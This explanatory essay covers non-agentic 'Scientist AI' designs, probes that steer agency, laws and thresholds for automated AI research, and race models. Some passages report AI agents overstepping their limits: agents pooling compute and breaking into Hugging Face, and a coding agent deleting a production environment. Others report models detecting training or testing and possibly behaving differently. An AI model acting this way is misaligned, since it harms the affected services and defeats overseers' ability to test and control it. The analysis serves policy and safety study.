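In an experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while each model processed one sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, as the training technique dropout does, or added random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify it easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. A model that detects dropout might infer that it is in training and behave differently there. This is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiment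 did not test Scientist AI, which LawZero still describes as in development.

### Measuring and adjusting agency

Scientist AI would need a new method of training. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose adjusting the agency of existing language models instead. By agency they mean a model's tendencies, rather than the range of actions open to it. They divide it into three properties:

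- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. A billing agent that rewrites every file in its favorite style, whatever the job requires, has rigid preferences.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking. An agent might guess which of two accounts a customer meant.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, for instance by trying another approach when the first one fails.

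As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that reads some property from those numbers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on multi-step tasks that bring out each of the three properties. To adjust a property, software would change the activations h while the model runs:

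h ← h + αv,

where v is the direction associated with the property and α is the size of the adjustment. An operator would set a slider between −1 and 1 for each property, and a controller would vary α until the probe's reading matched the slider.

Boddy and Joseph proposed this method but did not test it. They expect readings of internal activity to be harder for a deceptive model to manipulate than its outputs, which is plausible but untested. Properties such as persistence may also be hard to separate from capability. An agent that tries another approach after a failure is usually better at its job than one that gives up, so reducing persistence might just produce a worse agent.

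The right settings are also uncertain. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, for reliability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face rarely gave up, which is a reason to be wary of high persistence there. If the measurements proved reliable, regulators could use them to set a legal maximum for agency.

### Why tools tend to become agents

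The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that non-agentic designs will lose to agents in the market. A program that only recommends trades earns less than one that places them itself before the price moves. Every decision left to a person adds wages and delay. As AI improves, the person catches fewer mistakes and accounts for a larger share of the delay, so a company that keeps people involved falls further behind competitors that don't.

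Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent. Learning well involves choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run, how long to think about a problem and when to use a calculator. A system that learns to make these choices can get more from the same computing power than one that absorbs a fixed set of data. Even a customer who wants only answers might therefore get better ones from an agent.

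Developments since 2016 support Gwern's argument. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that companies now reward models for sequences of actions that solve coding and mathematical problems. On one test of real software engineering tasks, the best score rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% in December. Other improvements probably contributed to this rise, but Scientist AI would have to do without much of this training.

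Suppose that a predictor matched the best agents anyway. Someone could still turn it into an agent with a short program. Let G be a goal and h the history of everything that has happened so far. The program asks the predictor about each available action a and chooses the one that maximizes

P(G | h, a).

It carries out that action, adds the result to h and queries the predictor again. The predictor still has no goal, but the combined system does, and it can pursue that goal with all of the predictor's intelligence. The earlier arguments about shutdown then apply in full. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident.

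### How far the replies go

One reply is to control the added software. In the 2026 design, choices outside the predictor follow explicit criteria that people can audit, and a guard checks the output. People could read the goal in ordinary code, whereas they can't reliably find a goal hidden inside a neural network. A company that ran the predictor on its own servers could also refuse customers whose questions seemed to be part of an agent's loop.

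These controls don't stop a thief or a rival government with its own copy of the predictor from removing the guard. The safety theorem also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that technical measures need support from security, regulation and treaties.

Using Scientist AI as a guard avoids much of the economic objection, because a company can keep its agents. An automated guard could check all 1,500 weekly changes in the earlier example, whereas staff have time to review only 200. Fewer people would then be involved in each decision, so the system as a whole would be more autonomous, and its safety would depend on the guard.

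But Bengio and colleagues say that a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that agents learn better, guards trained without acting will tend to be less capable than the agents they check. Judging a proposed action is often easier than coming up with it, so a somewhat weaker guard might be enough. That advantage shrinks if the agent tries to make a harmful action look harmless.

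The remaining reply is that many valuable uses of AI require only answers. A doctor may want a diagnosis, or a government may want a flood forecast, without wanting the system to act on it. Bengio told Time that people do not need agents to get AI's benefits. Drug discovery is a good test of that claim because it requires both knowledge and much practical work.

### Drug discovery

LawZero (2025) named drug discovery as a possible use when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. The table shows how a research team might divide the work.

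| Step | What a predictor could provide | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body | The probability that blocking it would slow the disease | Researchers choose |
| Propose molecules | Candidates with estimates of strength and toxicity | Researchers choose |
| Choose an experiment | An estimate of how much each would teach | Researchers approve |
| Make and test the compound | Warnings about likely hazards | Technicians or a laboratory robot |
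| Interpret the result | Updated weights for each theory | No action needed |
| Test the drug in patients | Forecasts of benefits and harms | Doctors, with permission from patients and regulators |

Choosing an experiment looks most like a job for an agent, since it is the kind of choice that Gwern thinks makes agents better learners. Bengio and colleagues would treat it as a calculation. The information gained from an experiment with a yes-or-no result is

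H(result) − average H(result | theory),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about a result with probability p. An experiment is informative if its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew which theory was true.

In the liver injury case, researchers could test stored blood for the virus. Suppose a positive result has a 90% chance under the virus theory and a 10% chance under the drug theory. With the weights of two-thirds and one-third, the test provides about 0.48 bits of information. Repeating the liver tests, which have a 70% chance of being abnormal again under the virus theory and 80% under the drug theory, provides only about 0.01 bits. The blood test is much more informative, and the calculation involves no preference about which theory is true.

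There are too many possible experiments to check each one this way, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose informative ones. This brings back a little of the danger, since a system that seeks information might favor plans that tamper with the source of that information. They suggest excluding such plans from the experiments the network can consider and having a guard check its proposals.

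Making and testing the compound requires a system that can act, but it need not be a general agent. A robot that can handle only the equipment on its own bench may be autonomous and fairly safe. Some researchers want more autonomy than this. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and use the results to start the cycle again.

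The share of time this saves depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds, each test takes five days because cells have to grow, and a researcher spends a day reviewing each result and approving the next test. Removing the researcher shortens the project from 120 days to 100. If each test takes only two hours, removing the same review shortens it from about 22 days to less than two. Trials in patients often take years, so for most drugs a saving of 20 days would be a small part of the total. Independent action matters much more in fields where experiments are fast and researchers need thousands of them, and software is the clearest example.

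A system without goals of its own can still be misused. A predictor that estimates toxicity for a drug company could do the same for someone designing a poison. To prevent this, a guard would have to screen the questions and answers as well as any actions.

### What wide or partial adoption would change

If Scientist AI worked and most developers adopted it, people would be more likely to keep the power to correct advanced AI, because the most capable systems would have no reason to resist. Many scientific benefits would still arrive, though they would be delayed most in fields where experiments are quick. The published scenario Tool AI describes roughly this future.

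Adopting Scientist AI might not stop AI progress from accelerating. Bengio and colleagues want it to help researchers design superintelligent systems safely, and a system that predicted which training methods would work could speed up AI research considerably. People would still decide which results went into the next model, so they could slow progress. The design also does little to spread power. An honest predictor is most useful to whoever controls access to it, and a government could use its forecasts to suppress opposition.

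It seems more likely that only some developers would adopt Scientist AI. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories still favor autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. Their agents would remain as dangerous as before unless the laboratories installed guards, and competition would put more cautious developers at a disadvantage. The cautious developers could still use Scientist AI to find weaknesses in their own defenses or to forecast what other people's agents might do. But because the system only answers questions, someone would still have to act on its advice, even if an attack unfolded within minutes.

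Bengio and colleagues accept that defending humanity against a rogue system may require a safe superintelligent agent. They hope Scientist AI will help researchers learn whether such an agent is possible and how to build one. If enough developers keep building agents without safeguards, those who had avoided building agents may therefore end up building one.

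## Laws and company rules that restrict autonomy

Most leading laboratories still favor agents, so the law may determine how many of them keep people involved. Every rule needs a trigger that makes it apply. This can be a system's use, its properties, or its role in building other AI systems. A rule might apply to the billing agent because it began scoring customers' credit, because it ran on a very capable model, or because its owner used it to train a new model.

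### Rules for particular uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and judging who qualifies for credit. Article 14 requires developers to make human oversight of these systems possible. A person must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it with a button or something similar. Developers check for themselves whether most of these systems comply. National authorities can fine developers who fail in their duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

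Autonomy has little effect on which systems Article 14 covers. It covers a program that only recommends a credit score, but probably not the billing agent, even if that agent can delete every customer record without human approval.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 also suits agents badly where it does apply. A stop button helps if halting leaves everything in a safe state, but an agent may already have placed orders that nobody can cancel. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Article 14 relies mainly on a person's attention, but controlling a fast agent also requires automatic logging and software that detects unusual behavior.

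The Act's accuracy requirement also fits agents poorly, because an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single answer is correct. Technical standards could settle how to apply such duties to agents, but by May 2026 they had been delayed until late 2026.

A separate part of the Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever the models are used for. Gardhouse and Oueslati find the guidance vague on how to prevent loss of control over agents and on who is responsible when interactions between several agents cause harm. The OpenAI agents that shared notes before breaking into Hugging Face posed a risk of this kind.

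### Rules for the most capable systems

The US government relies mostly on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord of September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord focuses on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House has since set a deadline of December 31 for hiring the external auditors, but because the accord is voluntary, it carries no fine for a company that misses the date.

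Some state laws go further, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make developers publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally. But neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, D.C.

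By early December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would create legal duties, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a narrower proposal.

| Bill | Main restriction | Who checks | What the government could do |
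|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers submit to evaluation but face no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Independent organizations | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block release, order an emergency halt, impose civil penalties |
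| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must keep the ability to shut their systems down | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown; fine companies up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

The details of these bills could exclude the incidents that worry their sponsors. Lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill probably wouldn't have applied to that incident. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

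A license for release has a similar gap, because a company could keep its most capable model for its own research and never apply for a license. The SAFE AI Act would close the gap by having evaluators test models before internal use too. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and a report on any critical safety incident within 72 hours. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it.

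The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The harm could come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or autonomous action "without meaningful human oversight".

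Anthropic circulated a bill in October that would let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The imminence requirement is a poor fit for automated AI research, because a flaw could pass through several generations of models before any particular harm was imminent.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, and both parties have shown interest in regulating frontier models. But the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

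### Aguirre's liability rules and safety tiers

Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, a combination he considers dangerous. Under ordinary liability, an injured person must show that somebody was at fault, which is difficult when nobody fully understands why an AI system acted as it did. Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its system causes even if the developer took reasonable care. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

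Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a $5 million safeguard would remove that risk. If victims could prove fault only one time in five, the developer's expected liability would be $2 million, less than the safeguard costs. Under strict liability, it would be $10 million, and the safeguard would be worth buying.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The safety case might show that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The developer could also stay well below the caps on computing power, which are 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, including training, and 10²⁰ operations per second when the model runs. Regulation would depend on the same properties.

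| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on major harm, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
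| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system counts as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out complex tasks without much supervision. A coding agent that waits for approval would therefore qualify, because its owner can switch off the approval prompt. This definition accounts for how easily autonomy can be restored, but it treats a careful owner who keeps the prompt on the same as one who switches it off.

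The tiers have aged quickly. In March 2025, Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy or strong intelligence. Today's best agents can finish tasks that take an expert a week and probably meet all three definitions, so tier 3 would cover many commercial products. The computing caps also become looser as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition falls 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a cap would have to fall about 16-fold in three years to keep out equally capable systems.

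Liability is also weakest against the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion in damage, and nobody could sue after a permanent loss of control. Aguirre would therefore let judges halt dangerous work before any harm occurs. The SAFE AI Act takes a partly similar approach. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### Rules for AI that builds AI

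Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, make companies set and keep limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In Burtsev's model, a limit on inputs such as chips would mainly slow research, while required oversight could lower closure and so weaken the feedback loop.

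Most of these powers would start 18 months after the bill became law, although the government could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If the length of tasks that models can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

California might act sooner. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement and to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would limit the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. The legislature has not yet considered the plan.

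Representative Ro Khanna has planned a stricter measure that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Its effect would depend almost entirely on how it defines self-improving AI. A broad definition would outlaw the coding agents that every leading laboratory already uses, while a narrow one, limited to AI that builds its successor with no human help, would let a company avoid the ban by keeping one person in the process.

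Company rules already contain thresholds of this kind. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promised to strengthen security at the High level and to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company judges for itself whether a model has reached either level.

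Anthropic makes any newly trained model that advances the frontier wait 14 days before working on future models, except on safety, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the political blog Freedom Bunker. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. His other proposals, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, include independent safety tests and a government power to block unsafe models.

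Burtsev's formula for a fast-moving loop gives a rough idea of the effect of such delays. In the formula, growth is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research, so doubling τ would halve growth.

| Waiting period | Reduction in growth rate if τ is six months | Reduction if τ is one month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 32% |
| 60 days | 25% | 67% |
| 90 days | 33% | 75% |

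These figures are upper estimates, because a company's older models could continue research while the new one waited. The wait couldn't stop a self-amplifying loop, but it would give people time to study a model before it influenced its successor, which is Amodei's main argument for the wait.

### Four minimum safeguards

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but they did not say what would count as meaningful approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the idea more practical after a two-day workshop with 20 experts. Their paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposes four safeguards that developers should have ready before AI reaches two thresholds.

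A laboratory crosses Threshold One when its agents do most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would cost the laboratory more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Before then, developers should have two safeguards:

- Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe. They don't let AI judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.
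- The company can detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting a training run that nobody authorized. These tools must work even if the agents try to defeat them.

Threshold Two concerns rapid improvement toward catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. AI crosses it if agents could get there quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They would also have to do it with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Two more safeguards should be in place by that point:

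- The company quickly tells its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- Its security is good enough to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

OpenAI's staff survey roughly indicates how close the company is to Threshold One. The median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount for the most advanced agents, which is close to half, and losing every agent might be a larger loss than that. If so, the first pair of safeguards may already be due at OpenAI. The agents' pooling of computing power on a shared message board is evidence that the company's detection of misuse was inadequate in mid-2026.

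Threshold Two is far harder to test, because the most direct test is to let agents try to reach catastrophic capabilities in a year. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also estimate that most of the safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that waited for clear proof would start too late. Nobody is responsible for deciding when a laboratory has crossed a threshold, and a company that ignored the recommendations would face no penalty.

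### Moving resources when a threshold is passed

The Institute for Progress scheme would trigger a response when a threshold is reached, without stopping AI development. It followed a request by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies for the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the scheme, found the request too vague to act on.

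Under the proposal, CAISI would draw up guidelines with advice from companies and outside experts. The guidelines would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would consider incentives for it to move computing power and staff out of that research. Those resources could go to making AI safer, strengthening society's defenses, or spreading existing AI.

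A company might have 50,000 chips doing automated AI research, 10,000 doing safety research and 40,000 serving customers. After passing a threshold, it might move 30,000 chips out of automated research and split them equally between the other two uses. Capabilities would improve more slowly, but customers would get more computing power and safety researchers would get two and a half times as much. A pause on all AI work would leave the chips idle.

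Fist and colleagues give four illustrations of a threshold, none of which they formally propose:

- Capabilities improve faster than a set rate, on tests that models have not yet mastered.
- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- An AI system helps to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set cost.
- Misaligned systems cause more than a set amount of harm within a given period.

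The encryption example has nearly been tested in practice. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, the National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade of cryptographic standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries would cross the line. A regulator would need confidential access to decide even this fairly concrete case.

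Moving resources is also less simple than in the example. Research that makes agents follow instructions more reliably counts as safety work, but it also makes them more useful for AI research. Companies can also use customers' payments to buy more chips, which strengthens the economic feedback loop.

The scheme is also a weak restraint. Passing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of a response, and Fist and colleagues do not think current levels of automation justify one. They want the plans ready because they fear that a frightened public would otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers. That is a good reason to prepare, but a company that expected to win a race by ignoring the incentives might stop only if legally ordered to.

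### Whether anyone can define the threshold

Many AI researchers doubt that a fixed threshold can track the danger from AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet the researchers were divided on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

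One objection, from a forecasting researcher, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Published figures from 2026 support this.

| Possible threshold | Recent evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a company's code | More than 80% at Anthropic | AI wrote over 75% at Google while people still contributed to about 88% of changes |
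| Losing the agents would hurt more than losing half the staff | OpenAI researchers would give up 40% of headcount | The question was hypothetical, and staff might answer differently if a restriction depended on it |
| Progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before | The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and confirmation takes months |
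| Capabilities grow faster than a set rate | Google's index grew about 30% faster than before | The change was not statistically significant after six months |
| AI research by AI uses more than a set amount of computing power | The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months | People and agents design many experiments together, so a company could dispute which ones count |

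A cap on computing power looks like the most practical of these, since inspectors can count chips and measure their use. It would still need regular revision, because better algorithms let agents do more with the same chips.

Some participants thought such rules would be harder to enforce than to define. A researcher at a leading company called it "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following them, and others feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Participants also worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and that one drawn too late would have no effect. One company researcher predicted that AI might pass any near-term threshold without much happening, which would make the line look silly in hindsight.

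But crude rules are harder to argue with than flexible ones. A former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company under commercial pressure can argue at length about whether its oversight is "meaningful", but it has less room to argue about a limit of 10,000 chips.

Almost all the participants favored more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, where outsiders would see little unless reporting were required. These opinions come from a small, self-selected group, and Field and colleagues did not randomly choose the 182 researchers they invited. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

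The objections are strongest against a threshold that automatically bans research. They matter less if crossing the threshold triggers an inspection, because a false alarm then wastes some staff time instead of months of work. A company might have to report when agents design half of its experiments, and admit inspectors when its capabilities grow unusually fast. It would need approval to continue only if the inspectors found that staff couldn't explain what was going into the next model. Comprehension audits could supply that evidence.

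Such a system would depend on how quickly inspectors could act. OpenAI was slow to act after its own staff discovered the agents' message board, and a government inspector would usually start with less information than those staff had.

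## Competition and international agreement

Inspectors can enforce a limit only on the companies they inspect. If a limit slows one laboratory but not its rivals, that laboratory may lose customers, investors and researchers, which gives it more reason to drop the limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

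According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. In 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But it released Astra even though the people testing the model had found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, and had told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether it was safe.

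Anthropic has since put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and a year's delay would test investors' patience much more.

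### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) calculates how far competition can push developers to take risks. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

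In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model doesn't include autonomy, but safety can stand for any precaution that takes time, such as making agents wait for approval before their work goes into the next AI model.

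Suppose that two companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know it. The leader chooses a safety level S. Its rival can still overtake by choosing a level just below S − 0.3, which gives the rival an expected value of about S − 0.3. If the rival stays behind, the leader's project succeeds with probability S, and the rival gets S(1 − e). The rival is therefore content to stay behind only if

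S(1 − e) ≥ S − 0.3, or S ≤ 0.3/e.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 in capability and enmity is 1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can maintain 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. The size of the lead matters just as much. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 90%. This is discouraging because the industry's leaders are a few months apart.

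The calculation changes if nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. With n teams, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

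| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, the race is safer when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. More surprisingly, it is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't react in either way. The effect is larger when capability counts for more. With two teams, full enmity and μ (the importance of capability) at 2, the chance of disaster is 0% if teams know no one's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if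 each knows everyone's. However, adding teams reduces the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

Transparency can still help, because an agreement depends on knowing how careful a rival is, rather than how capable it is. Suppose the two companies in the example had to keep safety at 0.9 and each could verify that the other did. The leader would still win, since both would have given up the same amount of speed, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 10%. At an enmity of 0.5, the rival would benefit too, because its expected value would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. At an enmity of 1, it would gain nothing and so would have no reason to sign.

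The model assumes a single race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage even though OpenAI hadn't won a race. A newer model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, has two players and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarizes its four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. In the last case, cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't solve the problem. The laggard stops racing when it comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe, which is a reason to share evidence about incidents with rivals.

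### When gains spread between developers

Competitors also learn from one another by hiring each other's staff, reading each other's papers and using each other's tools. Burtsev extends his single-developer model to include this. Each company keeps its own reproduction number and gets another number for how much it gains from every other company's improvements. The reproduction number for the whole group is the factor by which an improvement eventually grows from one cycle to the next as it circulates among the companies.

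If three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.5 on their own, and each also picks up 0.3 from each of the other two, the group can amplify its own progress. When all three get slightly ahead of where they would otherwise have been, that lead becomes 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as large after one cycle. This puts the group above the threshold for self-amplification, although each company alone is well below it.

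If one of the three companies limits its agents and halves its own number to 0.25, the group's number falls only to about 1.03. If that company withdrew, neither giving nor receiving improvements, the other two would be left at 0.8 and the loop would fade. In a group of ten equal companies with the same total, if one withdrew, the others would be left at about 1.03. One company's restraint therefore helps somewhat, and it helps more when there are few companies or when the others depend heavily on that one.

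Burtsev doesn't simulate a limit on a single company. He does simulate three ways of organizing the industry, starting from the weak-amplification scenario.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback within each developer | Leader exactly at the threshold, others below | All below | All below |
| Sharing | Weak | Strong | Uneven, mostly between the leading blocs |
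| Research effort (reference = 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before gains return | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Years to AGI | 10.40 | 9.75 | 8.97 |
| Years from AGI to ASI | 6.13 | 2.82 | 4.45 |

Burtsev chose these settings for illustration, and several change at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of sharing. Still, the open ecosystem has the lowest research effort and the shortest interval between AGI and ASI. A regulator who measured each developer in that ecosystem separately would find none above the threshold. The regulator would also have to measure what the developers share with each other to know whether the loop was amplifying itself.

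A company that accepts a limit on its AI systems' autonomy can undo part of the limit's effect by publishing its methods or letting them be stolen, because competitors that haven't accepted the limit can then use them. But secrecy also slows the spread of safety methods, which reach other companies through the same channels.

### Offers to slow down together

A company that cannot hold back for long on its own can offer to do so if others do too. Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026, writing that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who was in front. An agreement would have to cover several well-funded laboratories in several countries and specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

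Fortune (2026) noted that the offer came a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused the company of using safety rules to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. Making a conditional offer carries little risk as long as nobody can meet the condition. But the offer publicly commits the company to a test that others could later hold it to. Building the means of verification would show whether the company meant it.

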